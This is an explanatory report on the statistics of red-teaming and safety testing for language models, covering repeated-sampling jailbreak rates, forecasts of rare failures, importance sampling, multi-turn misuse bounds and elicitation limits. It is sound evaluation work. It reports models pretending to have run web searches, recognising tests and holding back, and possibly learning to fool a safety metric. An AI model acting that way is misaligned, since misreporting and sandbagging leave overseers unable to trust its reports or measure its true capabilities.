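The ranking of attacks also changed with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one method had a lower success rate than another on the first attempt but a higher one by the 15th. Someone comparing only first attempts would have misjudged which method was the greater threat to a model that attackers can query repeatedly.

SABER has limits that matter for rare failures. The beta distribution passed a statistical test of fit in nine of the 12 combinations. The others had borderline results or too many requests that almost always or almost never succeeded. When the predictions were wrong, they tended to be too low. The basic model also implies that every request succeeds given enough attempts. Feng and colleagues offer an extension in which some requests have a hit rate of exactly zero, so the success rate levels off below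 100%. But 100 attempts can't distinguish a request with a hit rate of zero from one with a hit rate of one in 100,000.

SABER also needs some hits to give a useful forecast for larger numbers of attempts. If every attempt at every request misses, the best fit has α = 0, and SABER predicts that no request will ever break. A clean run can't be used to estimate ρ either, because identical results don't show whether results within a cluster are more alike than results between clusters.

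Feng and colleagues also simulated different ways to divide 10,000 attempts among requests. They estimated α most precisely with about ten attempts at each of 1,000 requests. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling* (2025) studies a similar allocation question, using up to about 100 attempts per problem to predict success rates at up to 10,000 attempts. Its tests include the AdvBench prompts.

### What repeated-sampling tests have found

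Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing sends the same prompts many times to measure how often a model fails in sustained use. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* applied it to four models with 90 prompts from 18 risk categories. With three responses per prompt, two of the models looked almost equally safe, with GPT-OSS-20B scoring 0.989 out of 1 and Gemma 3N E4B scoring 0.978. With 100 responses per prompt, GPT-OSS failed 7.8% of the time and Gemma 19.5%.

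The number of responses probably doesn't explain most of this difference. Three responses per prompt estimate the same average failure rate as 100 do, only less precisely. Under the paper's scoring table, the 100-response results would score about 0.92 and 0.88, and chance is unlikely to explain gaps that large. The judge may have scored responses differently in the two phases.

The rates also depend on the definition of failure. The 7.8% and 19.5% include incoherent answers and answers that avoided the request without clearly refusing it. The rates for harmful answers alone were 1.3% and 5.4%.

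Repeated sampling does show how many prompts can ever fail. For all four models, fewer prompts had no failures after repeated sampling than after three responses. A prompt with a 5% failure rate will usually produce no failures in three responses, but has only a 0.6% chance of producing none in 100. The average failure rates settled after about 20 to 50 responses per prompt.

According to the paper, conditions on the provider's servers could make the responses correlated, which would make its uncertainty estimates too low. The 9,000 responses per model also come from only 90 prompts, so they are much better evidence about those prompts than about the 18 categories.

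### Testers who adapt

When an expert adapts each message to the last reply, the whole campaign counts as one attempt. Kaur thinks testers are most likely to overstate their evidence by counting each message as a separate attempt.

Suppose three experts each run a campaign of 100 probes and none gets a hit. Counted as 300 attempts, the clean run gives a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the hit rate. Counted as three campaigns, it gives

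1 − 0.05^(1/3) = 63%

The result is therefore compatible with a model that would fail in more than half of such campaigns. Without other information, it takes 59 clean campaigns to bring the bound below 5%.

The formula still gives an upper bound when an expert adapts each probe to earlier results, provided that every probe has at least a probability p of a hit, whatever happened before it. The chance that k probes all miss is then at most (1 − p)^k, because it is the product of each probe's chance of missing given that the earlier ones missed. This condition is hard to defend, though, because repeated failures make it more likely that the expert's whole approach doesn't work on this model. After 50 failed probes, the next one's chance of a hit may be far below the first one's.

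Campaigns are expensive, but each one can be very informative. If skilled testers succeed in 90% of campaigns against a model that has the capability, a single campaign has a 10% chance of missing it. Matching that would take 2,302 independent prompts, each with a hit rate of 0.001.

Testers can estimate a campaign's hit rate by running campaigns against a positive control. If they succeed in nine of ten, the lower 95% confidence limit on their success rate is 61%. At that limit, three independent campaigns against a new model that has the capability would all miss it 6.1% of the time, and four would all miss it 2.4% of the time. These figures assume that the capability is as easy to elicit from the new model as from the control.

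It also requires the campaigns to be independent of one another. Four campaigns by one expert, or by four colleagues who share notes, can all fail because nobody thought of the approach that works. The chance of that is another b, and further campaigns by the same people won't reduce it.

### When independence is defensible

Testers can't prove that their attempts were independent, but some features of a test make the assumption more reasonable:

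- The testers draw each prompt at random from a distribution they have described. With a new draw for every attempt, differences between prompts are already part of the average hit rate, and readers can see which prompts the claim covers.
- Every attempt starts in a fresh session, with no memory, files or stored answers from earlier ones. Zhou and colleagues warn that a provider's caching, or changes in its service during the test, could link runs that look separate.
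- Separate teams work without sharing notes, prompts or tools until they have finished. Two teams that start from the same published list of attacks are less separate than they appear.
- The run uses several templates and more than one kind of judge, includes runs of a positive control, and relies only on judges that the testers have checked on confirmed hits from the category in question.
- The testers report ρ, the number of clusters and the number of attempts in each. They have to measure ρ on data that contain hits, such as results from a positive control or an earlier model. In the programming test, two or three runs per problem were enough for a reasonable estimate.
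- The testers state a value for b, the chance that some shared cause they haven't found made a hit impossible, and they include it in the miss probability. Even a rough value is more cautious than leaving it out, which sets b to zero.

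## From test attempts to deployment scale

Even when attempts are independent, a test covers far fewer queries than a model will handle after release. The miss formula also works for later use. If N uses are independent and each has hit rate p, the probability of at least one hit is

1 − (1 − p)^N

and the expected number of hits is Np. N counts only uses like the ones in the test. If the testers tried jailbreaks, N is the number of jailbreak attempts, not the number of all conversations.

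In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) give the example of a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. That makes one harmful output a day on average. They treat this average, Np for N queries with probability p each, as the probability of at least one harmful output, but the two are close only when Np is small. Here the probability is 63%, because some days have several harmful outputs and others have none.

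### What a clean run allows after release

After 1,000 clean attempts, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.3% on the hit rate. At that rate, a million uses would produce about 3,000 hits.

A developer may want the chance of any hit at all to stay below 5%. The hit rate must then be low enough that (1 − p)^N is at least 0.95. A clean run of k attempts shows this with 95% confidence if (1 − p)^k is no more than 0.05 at the same p. Taking logarithms and dividing one condition by the other gives

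k / N = ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4

The developer therefore needs about 58 clean test attempts for each later use, or 58 million for a million uses. A clean run of 1,000 attempts is enough for only 17 uses.

| Clean attempts | Hits allowed in a million uses (95% bound) | Uses with at most a 5% chance of any hit | Chance that the next million uses are all clean (uniform prior) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 17 | 0.1% |
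| 10,000 | 300 | 171 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 30 | 1,712 | 9% |
| 1,000,000 | 3 | 17,122 | 50% |

For the last column, averaging (1 − p)^N over the posterior from a uniform prior gives the probability that the next N uses are all clean:

(k + 1) / (k + N + 1)

When N = k, another run of the same length has only slightly more than an even chance of being clean, as Littlewood and Strigini found for software.

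Under the uniform prior, the next N uses are 95% likely to all be clean after about 19N clean attempts. The confidence bound's figure of 58N is higher because it uses the highest hit rate that the test leaves plausible, while this calculation averages over all hit rates. The prior matters here as much as it did for the bound. The Jeffreys prior puts more weight on very low hit rates, and under it the next k uses are all clean with probability 71%. After 1,000 clean attempts, the next million uses are all clean with probability 3%, compared with 0.1% under the uniform prior.

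### Forecasts from near misses

A refusal counts as a miss whether the model had a one-in-ten or a one-in-a-billion chance of complying. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use such differences in probability to predict failures that their tests were too small to include. They define a query's elicitation probability, written q here, as the chance that one sampled response to it shows the behaviour. Whereas SABER predicts what happens when attackers repeat the same requests, this method predicts the highest q among many new queries.

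The forecast has four steps:

1. Estimate q for every test query.
2. Convert each q to a score, −ln(−ln q), which rises with q and spreads out the very small values.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. With 1,000 test queries, the top score stands for about one query in 1,000, the second for two in 1,000, and so on.
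4. Extend the line to one query in N, read off the score and convert it back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the far tail approaches one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape, which gives the straight line.

On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies ln q by the same factor. Suppose one test query in 100 has a q of at least 10^−6, and one in 1,000 has a q of at least 10^−4. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. Shrinking it by a third again gives 10^−2.67, or one in 460, for the worst of 10,000 queries, and repeating the step gives about one in 60 for the worst of 100,000. A test with one response to each of 1,000 queries would probably be clean despite this forecast.

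The developer can also use the forecast values to estimate the chance of at least one hit when each query gets one response:

1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) … (1 − q_N)

The chance of at least one failure during deployment can be high even if no single query is likely to cause one. With 100,000 independent queries that each have a one in 100,000 chance of failure, it is about 63%.

In their main experiments, Jones and colleagues had a model write queries asking for instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They split the queries into small test sets and large "deployment" sets to compare each forecast with the true maximum. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all settings, with 100 to 1,000 test queries and 10,000 to 90,000 deployment queries, 72% were.

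The forecasts' average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of forecasts were off by at most one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which a program can calculate without sampling any responses. That probability excludes harmful answers with different wording. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 or 500 responses to each query and checked them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether the highest q would exceed 0.5.

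The method can work even when no test query produces the failure, but it requires the line to stay straight well beyond the test data and the test and deployment queries to come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues met the second condition by drawing both sets of queries from one pool. They did not study attackers who adapt, and their deployments were at most 1,000 times as large as their tests.

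### Where the forecast goes wrong

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) divides the forecast's error into parts. One is noise from the small number of top scores, which usually makes the forecast too high. That may help explain why Jones and colleagues underestimated only a third of the time. Another comes from curvature in the tail, which can make the forecast too high or too low. A third arises when deployment includes a rare, risky kind of query that the test missed. This always makes the forecast too low, because the line describes only the kinds of query in the test.

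They tested the method on real user prompts labeled toxic in the WildChat dataset, and measured risk as the probability that a response begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one case, which they chose to illustrate a large error, the forecast from 250 test prompts was about 60 times lower than the highest risk among 2,050 other prompts.

The forecast gets worse if the test also draws from a different distribution than deployment. In one experiment where a model had to keep a password secret, the squared forecast error rose from 3.1 to 13.8 when the test used only the mildest family of attacks and deployment used the others. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be very similar by common overall measures and still have arbitrarily different worst queries once the deployment is large enough.

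Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to train the model until its highest scores do follow a straight line. In the password experiment, this cut the squared error by a factor of about 60. But the training needs examples of the rare attacks, and a model might learn to lower its scores without becoming safer, for instance by revealing the password later in its reply. They therefore recommend checking the trained model with measurements that the training didn't use. When they checked 8,064 longer replies from each of several models, the trained model never revealed the password, while the original revealed it 388 times.

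### Importance sampling

If testers know where failures are likely, they can use importance sampling, which means testing those cases more often and then correcting for the oversampling. Each hit gets a weight equal to the probability of drawing that query in normal use divided by the probability of drawing it in the test. The estimated hit rate is the sum of the weights divided by the number of attempts.

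Suppose one query in 1,000 mixes two languages, and the model fails on 20% of those and on no others. The hit rate is 0.02%, so 1,000 ordinary attempts miss the failure 82% of the time. If the testers instead pick a mixed-language query half the time, they can expect 100 hits in 1,000 attempts. Each hit has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 1/500, and the estimate is

100 × (1/500) / 1,000 = 0.02%

The standard error is about 9.5% of the estimate. Ordinary sampling would need about 555,000 attempts to be as precise.

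The correction works only if the testers also sample enough queries to catch other failures. Suppose the model also fails on one in 10,000 single-language queries. The true hit rate is then 0.03%, but the 500 or so single-language attempts will miss this second failure 95% of the time, and the estimate will stay near 0.02%. If one such hit turns up, its weight is about 2, which raises the estimate roughly elevenfold. The small standard error is therefore little evidence against failures that the testers didn't expect. If they never sample some kind of query, no weight can correct for the omission. The testers also need to know how common each query is in normal use, because the weights depend on it.

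Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to a model's responses instead of its queries. They alter the model's internal activity so that it refuses less often, sample from this unsafe version, and weight each harmful response by the original model's probability of writing it divided by the unsafe version's. On tests of misuse and misalignment, their method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling to produce matching estimates. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, which uses the splitting method, suggests that better estimates of q could also improve Jones and colleagues' forecasts.

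Angell and colleagues had already shown that repeated random sampling can find harmful answers that a single response misses. They sent 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, to five models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it generated 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

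The method's weak points are the judge and the unsafe version of the model, which must produce the same kinds of harmful response as the original. Testers also need access to the model's internals. Angell and colleagues' main comparison left out requests that produced no harmful responses in 10,000 ordinary samples, so it doesn't directly check the smallest estimates, some of which were below one in a billion.

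An accurate q for one query may also be a poor estimate for a slightly different one. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one request, the model Phi-4 had an estimated chance of giving a harmful answer of about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. A developer who tested only the original would have badly underestimated the risk from users who word the request differently.

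### Sampling where failures concentrate

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, use importance sampling without knowing in advance where a model fails. "Five nines" means 99.999% accuracy, or ten failures in a million uses. Estimating such a failure rate with a standard error of one in a million takes about ten million attempts with ordinary sampling.

They took school maths problems and varied the names and numbers to make about 100,000 versions of each. They tested three fairly small models, taking each model's most common answer out of several as its final answer. The failures clustered on particular values. On one problem, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's errors occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7. On another, 81% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's errors occurred when an area was 35.

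To find such values, a program starts by drawing all values equally often. It identifies which ones appear in the failures, draws those more often, and repeats this for ten rounds. Between 10% and 50% of the final draws still come from the original distribution, which keeps any single weight from becoming too large. The program then weights the failures to estimate the overall rate.

In the best case, this method needed 1/156 as many inferences as ordinary sampling for an equally narrow confidence interval. The next best combination of model and problem reduced the number by a factor of about 17, and some combinations saved almost nothing. The best result came from Gemini with a majority vote over 16 answers. With a vote over four, the same model and problem saved only 6%. Voting removes random errors and leaves systematic ones, which are easier to target. A red team that counts any single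 harmful response as a hit can't remove random failures this way.

This method relies on failures clustering around features that the program can vary. It also needs some failures to learn from, because a round without any leaves the sampling unchanged. For combinations with no failures in a million attempts, Kim and colleagues reported the exact binomial interval, with an upper limit of 0.00053%. Importance sampling can measure the rate of a known failure with far fewer attempts, but it doesn't improve the bound from a clean run unless testers have another way to know where to look.

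### Certified bounds for conversations

Someone planning misuse may spread a harmful request over several messages. Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, use a framework called C3LLM to estimate how often this works. They link queries with similar meanings to form a graph, and define a conversation as a sequence of queries from the graph with no repeats. Even 100 queries give up to ten billion sequences of five, too many to test one by one.

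The testers choose a rule for drawing conversations at random. The simplest rule picks each query without regard to the links between related queries. Another follows those links, so that each query relates to the one before, and can also require the conversation to end with a harmful request. A third makes the next query more likely to move closer to the harmful goal if the model answers, and more likely to move away if it refuses.

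The testers draw many conversations by the same rule, and a judge marks each one as a hit if any reply reveals the harmful information. The Clopper–Pearson method then gives a confidence interval for the hit rate. Each conversation counts as one attempt, so only the conversations have to be independent, and drawing each one afresh makes them so.

A plain-language account by some of the researchers, also called *How catastrophic is your LLM?*, reports a lower bound of over 70% for DeepSeek-R1 on cybercrime conversations drawn by one rule. This means that, at the stated confidence level, at least that share of such conversations would produce a harmful answer, not that 70% of real attacks would succeed. Claude Sonnet 4 and Amazon's Nova Premier had the lowest risks of the models tested.

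The choice of distribution is therefore the weak assumption. Real attackers can write queries that aren't in the graph, and they may adapt more cleverly than the rule. A high lower bound is useful because it shows that a simple random procedure often gets harmful answers. A low upper bound is harder to apply to real attackers because it covers only conversations the procedure would draw.

### When real queries differ from test queries

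All of these methods estimate risk for some distribution of queries, but real users' queries may follow a different one. Kaur calls the match between the two "distributional validity" and lists it separately from sample size.

If testers can limit how different the two distributions are, they can still use a clean run. Suppose that no kind of query is more than r times as common in use as it was in the test, and that the model fails equally often on each kind in both settings. Each kind then contributes at most r times as many hits per use as it did per attempt, so

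hit rate in use ≤ r × hit rate in the test

With r = 5, a clean run of 1,000 gives a bound of 1.5% instead of 0.3%, and the developer needs about 292 clean attempts per use instead of 58. If the test omits some kind of query, r has no upper limit and the clean run gives no bound.

OpenAI has measured how large the mismatch can be. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, and had a new model write the next reply. They used the rate of misbehaviour in these replies to predict the rate after release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says the company now uses this method alongside red-teaming.

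The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. Most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The largest error for GPT-5.4 involved "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a web search. The predicted rate was 1.7 per 100,000 conversations, and the real one was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To allow for an error of that size, a developer would need over 1,200 clean attempts per use.

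Most of that error came from the test setup rather than the queries. Williams and colleagues separated the two by replaying conversations with GPT-5.4 itself, which removed the difference in queries. With a perfect copy of the real environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. This is encouraging for ordinary chat, where users ask each new release much the same things as they asked the last. It is weaker evidence about attackers, who change their methods when old ones stop working.

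Older or less similar queries gave worse predictions. Predictions based on public WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. Outside researchers, who usually can't see a company's logs, could still use the public data for rough estimates.

Realistic queries also make a model less likely to recognise a test and hold back. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to tell tests from real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of conversations from traditional evaluations as tests, and 5.4% of real ones. On this and two other measures of test awareness, the rates for simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real use.

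Simulation doesn't remove the need for large samples. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. The formula gives a 9.5% chance of seeing at least one, yet a service with a billion conversations would have about 100 such failures. They suggest sampling risky conversations more often and reweighting the results, as in importance sampling. But if a new model has tools that earlier models lacked, old conversations may not contain the requests that would lead it to misuse those tools.

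## From a low hit rate to an absent capability

A test measures only how often its own procedure gets a hit, even if it uses exactly the queries that users will send. A developer who says that a model lacks a dangerous capability is claiming that no procedure available to the people the developer worries about would get a hit. To support that claim, the developer needs, besides the test results, a reason to think that those people couldn't do much better than the testers did.

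Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, give an example of a low hit rate that greatly understated a model's capability. In one security benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of memory errors called buffer overflows. A separate project then gave the same model a new scaffold, the software that supplies a model with tools and organises its work. With this scaffold, the model exploited 71% of the errors on its first attempt and all of them when it had several attempts. A larger sample with the original scaffold would have measured the 5% rate more precisely, but it would not have shown that the model could do better.

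### The posterior after a clean run

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a capability is present after a clean run. Let π be the probability, before the test, that the capability is present and shows in each attempt at rate p. With probability 1 − π it is absent and no attempt can be a hit. After k clean independent attempts, the probability that it is present is

π(1 − p)^k / [π(1 − p)^k + 1 − π]

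The numerator is the chance that the capability was present and every attempt missed it. The denominator is that chance plus the chance that the capability was absent.

Suppose π = 0.5 and a team makes 300 clean attempts. If p = 0.01, the posterior probability that the model has the capability falls to 4.7%. If p = 0.001, it falls only to 43%, because a model with the capability would still produce 300 clean attempts 74% of the time.

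Both figures assume that the procedure can reach the capability at all. Suppose there is a 20% chance that it can't, perhaps because the model would need a tool that the testers didn't provide. Like any shared cause, this puts a floor under the miss probability, which becomes 0.2 + 0.8(1 − p)^k. With p = 0.01, the posterior after 300 attempts is 19%. However many attempts the team adds, it never falls below

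0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) = 17%

If the team improved its procedure enough to halve the 20%, the floor would drop to 9%. After the first few hundred attempts, improving the procedure is a much better use of the team's time than more sampling.

| Prior probability that the capability is present | After 300 clean attempts, p = 0.01 | p = 0.001 | p = 0.01, with a 20% chance that the procedure can't reach it |
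|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 7.6% | 2.6% |
| 50% | 4.7% | 43% | 19% |
| 90% | 31% | 87% | 68% |

The prior matters as much as the test. A team that starts with a 10% probability that the capability is present ends with a low probability in every column, but in the p = 0.001 column, nearly all of its confidence that the capability is absent comes from the prior.

Testers seldom know p either. Suppose that π = 0.5 and that a capability, if present, is equally likely to show at a rate of 1%, 0.1% or 0.01%. After 300 clean attempts, the probability that the capability is present is still 37%. The attempts nearly rule out the 1% rate but are only weak evidence against the 0.01% rate, so the remaining probability is mostly for a capability that this procedure would rarely find.

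### The evidential ceiling

Bayes' rule is simpler in terms of odds, which here means the probability that a model is dangerous divided by the probability that it is acceptable. A test result multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how probable the result is if the model is dangerous, divided by how probable it is if the model is acceptable. Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds within a fixed testing budget.

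Kaur's main comparison is between two hit rates, a dangerous rate p and an acceptable rate p₀, and the examples usually set p₀ at half of p. The likelihood ratio of a clean run is then

[(1 − p) / (1 − p₀)]^k

For the 520 prompts in AdvBench, with p = 1% and p₀ = 0.5%, the ratio is 0.073, so a clean run cuts the odds of danger by a factor of nearly 14. With both rates a tenth as large, the ratio is 0.77, and someone who began at even odds would still put the probability of danger at 44% after a clean run.

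When the rates are small, the ratio is close to e^(−k(p − p₀)), so the largest affordable k determines the lowest rate at which a clean run is informative. With Kaur's limit of 100,000 attempts and p₀ = p/2, a clean run can halve the odds only if p is at least

ln 2 / (100,000 × 0.5) = 1.4 in 100,000

A tenfold reduction requires a rate of at least 4.6 in 100,000. Kaur doesn't claim that any category of chemical or biological misuse falls below that rate, since the true rates are contested and mostly unmeasured. But if testers suspect one does, Kaur advises them to look for other kinds of evidence instead of building a larger benchmark.

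The stakes determine how far the odds of danger need to fall. If releasing an unsafe model would do 100 times as much harm as an unnecessary delay, a regulator who starts at even odds needs a hundredfold reduction. By Kaur's calculation, that takes 915 clean attempts if p is 1% and 92,097 if p is 0.01%. A regulator who starts with a 10% probability of danger needs only an elevenfold reduction, which takes 478 attempts if p is 1%.

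Kaur also compares a clean run with a single hit. One hit in k attempts has the likelihood ratio

(p / p₀) × [(1 − p) / (1 − p₀)]^(k−1)

For AdvBench with p = 0.1% and p₀ = 0.05%, one hit multiplies the odds by 1.54, a larger shift than the clean run's factor of 0.77. The two shifts are equally strong at p = 0.13%, and above that rate the clean run shifts the odds more. At p = 1%, Kaur finds that a clean run provides 1.4 times as much evidence as one hit, measured on a logarithmic scale.

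That comparison ignores direction, so it is easy to misread. With 520 prompts, we should expect about five hits at a hit rate of 1%, and between two and three at 0.5%. A single hit therefore also favours the lower rate, and it cuts the odds of danger about sevenfold. Kaur acknowledges this reversal, which begins at twice the crossing rate, or 0.27% for AdvBench.

The crossing rate doesn't apply to a claim that the capability is absent. Under that claim p₀ is zero, so one genuine hit refutes it, however many other attempts are clean. Kaur treats this case separately. If the procedure would produce a false finding with probability ε, a reproduced hit multiplies the odds that the capability is present by 1/ε, or 100 when ε is 1%. Kaur adds that a clean run barely changes these odds "whatever n is", but this is true only while the expected number of hits, kp, is small. If the capability would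 show at a rate of 0.001, then 3,000 clean attempts reduce the odds by a factor of about 20.

The boundary also depends on the acceptable rate, p₀. If p₀ is zero, the lowest rate at which 100,000 clean attempts can halve the odds falls from 1.4 to 0.7 in 100,000. If p₀ is nine-tenths of the dangerous rate, it rises to 6.9 in 100,000. Distinguishing two models with similar failure rates therefore takes far more testing than distinguishing a capable model from an incapable one.

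Kaur's results assume roughly independent attempts, and they change completely if the attempts might share a blind spot. At p = 1% and p₀ = 0.5%, 458 clean attempts should cut the odds tenfold. If there is a 20% chance that the test would miss everything in either kind of model, the ratio is

(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.99^458) / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.995^458) = 0.74

The odds fall by only a quarter. With 5,000 clean attempts the ratio is almost exactly 1, because even the acceptable model should have produced about 25 hits by then. A clean run that long suggests the test is blind. If p₀ is zero, more attempts don't weaken the evidence in this way, but they can never cut the odds more than fivefold.

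Kaur also says the lower boundary would move if an adaptive method could find rare failures in fewer attempts than the usual 1/p or so. Kaur considers whether such a method exists to be the most important open question about the result.

### Discrimination and attack success

The same formula applies to expert campaigns if p and p₀ are the chances that one campaign gets a hit on a dangerous model and on an acceptable one. In Kaur's invented example, these chances are 90% and 10%, so one failed campaign has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9 and divides the odds that the model is dangerous by nine.

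The success rate on dangerous models can't show this by itself. If a procedure gets hits on 90% of dangerous models and 85% of acceptable ones, a failure cuts the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of only 1.5. Five independent failures cut them by a factor of 7.6, which is still less than one failure of the better procedure. If both rates are 90%, a failure provides no information. This could happen if the test counts any answer containing textbook chemistry as a hit, since a harmless model would produce those too. A procedure that gets hits on only half of dangerous models but never on an acceptable one is more useful than the 90%/85% procedure, because each failure halves the odds.

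Kaur describes discrimination as depending on the gap between the two rates, but the strength of the evidence from a clean run depends on the ratio of the miss probabilities. A procedure with rates of 99% and 90% has a gap of nine points, but its miss probabilities are 1% and 10%, so a clean run cuts the odds tenfold, slightly more than with the procedure that has a gap of 80 points. However, even an acceptable model would pass only one time in ten.

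Besides the positive control, testers therefore need to measure how often the procedure gets a hit on a model they already consider acceptable. Kaur thinks this rate is harder to obtain, since someone has to establish that the reference model is acceptable. If testers can only put an upper limit on p₀, they should use that limit, because assuming a lower value makes the clean run look like stronger evidence.

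### How much better elicitation adds

The 20% chance of a blind procedure was only an example, but evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that testers shouldn't assume the real chance is small. Much of this evidence concerns how much computation a model can use during an attempt. Testers usually limit this by capping the number of tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular raised these caps on their private cyber tasks. According to *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the cap rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The average run at the higher cap cost about $10, and none cost more than $60. A test with a low cap can therefore miss things an attacker could do with very little money.

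This problem is worst for long tasks. One of AISI's simulated networks, The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into completely. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model managed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. If testers had divided 300 million tokens into 100 attempts of 3 million, every attempt would probably have failed, and under the formula that would have counted as strong evidence. Ten failed attempts of 30 million would have counted as weaker evidence, but attempts of that size would have had some chance of finding the capability.

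AISI also estimates time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human would take, that the model completes 80% of the time. On AISI's shorter cyber tasks, the best models' horizon rose from about two hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. Lyptus Research found a similar effect with a different set of tasks. The Decoder reports that the cyber time horizon of GPT-5.3 Codex rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when its budget rose from two million to ten million tokens.

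More computing doesn't help everywhere. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, compared scores at the usual published budgets with scores at much larger ones:

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
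| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains in software were small partly because the starting budgets were already large. When AISI used one million tokens as the baseline instead, increasing the budget to ten million raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

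McFadyen and colleagues also let models submit more than one answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, this added 9.3 points when the model received no feedback on its earlier answers and 25.2 when it was told whether each one was right. Attackers often get such feedback automatically, because they can see whether an exploit worked. A test that allows one submission without feedback may therefore be harder than the real task.

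The best way to divide a fixed budget also varied. Ten short attempts beat one long attempt by 28 points on HealthBench but by only 3 points on FrontierMath, where three of the newest models did worse with ten. On tasks that need sustained work, raising k too far can make each attempt so short that p falls sharply.

Tools and instructions also matter. In *ClawsBench* (2026), which tests AI agents in simulated workplaces, 39% to 65% of baseline runs ended within three steps. The paper attributes this to a lack of information about the tools, not a lack of ability, and finds that scaffolding affected task success more than anything else it varied.

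The largest jumps in score from fine-tuning can come from removing refusals. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tested OpenAI's gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and retrain. The released version scored zero on a set of written questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. After OpenAI trained it to comply and to make better use of a web browser, it scored above the human expert baseline. A clean run on the released version would have been correct about that version but would have given no evidence about what the model could do after retraining.

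The same approach did little for hacking. The original model never refused the cyber tests, so there were no refusals to remove, and browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time. Wallace and colleagues also tried training the model on successful examples and having it choose among several next steps, but none of these extra methods added more than four points.

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) is further evidence that more elaborate elicitation doesn't always help. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared its own simple scaffolds with the specialised ones that Anthropic and OpenAI sell to programmers. Claude Code beat METR's scaffold in 50.7% of resamples of the results for Opus 4.5, and Codex did so in 14.5% for GPT-5. Neither difference was statistically significant. Raising Opus 4.5's token budget from 8 million to 32 million also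 barely changed its time horizon.

These results don't contradict AISI's, because METR used software tasks and already generous budgets. They show that testers can check for a plateau by raising the budget or changing the scaffold and seeing whether the score moves. But a plateau applies only to the methods tried, and it may not last. AISI and McFadyen and colleagues, whose data overlap, both find that newer models generally reach higher scores with large budgets, so a cap that was adequate for one model may be too low for its successor. A model may also underperform when it recognises a test.

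### Whether clean runs can rule a capability out

A clean run can support a claim that the model lacks a dangerous capability if the testers are better at elicitation than the people they worry about. *Safety Cases* (2024) sets out the usual argument. A red team lists ways to cause serious harm with the model and designs simpler tasks that the model would need to be able to do before it could help cause that harm. The model then fails those tasks even after fine-tuning. The argument also needs evidence that fine-tuning reliably brings out the abilities the tasks require, and that the red team is about as good as real users at thinking of harmful strategies.

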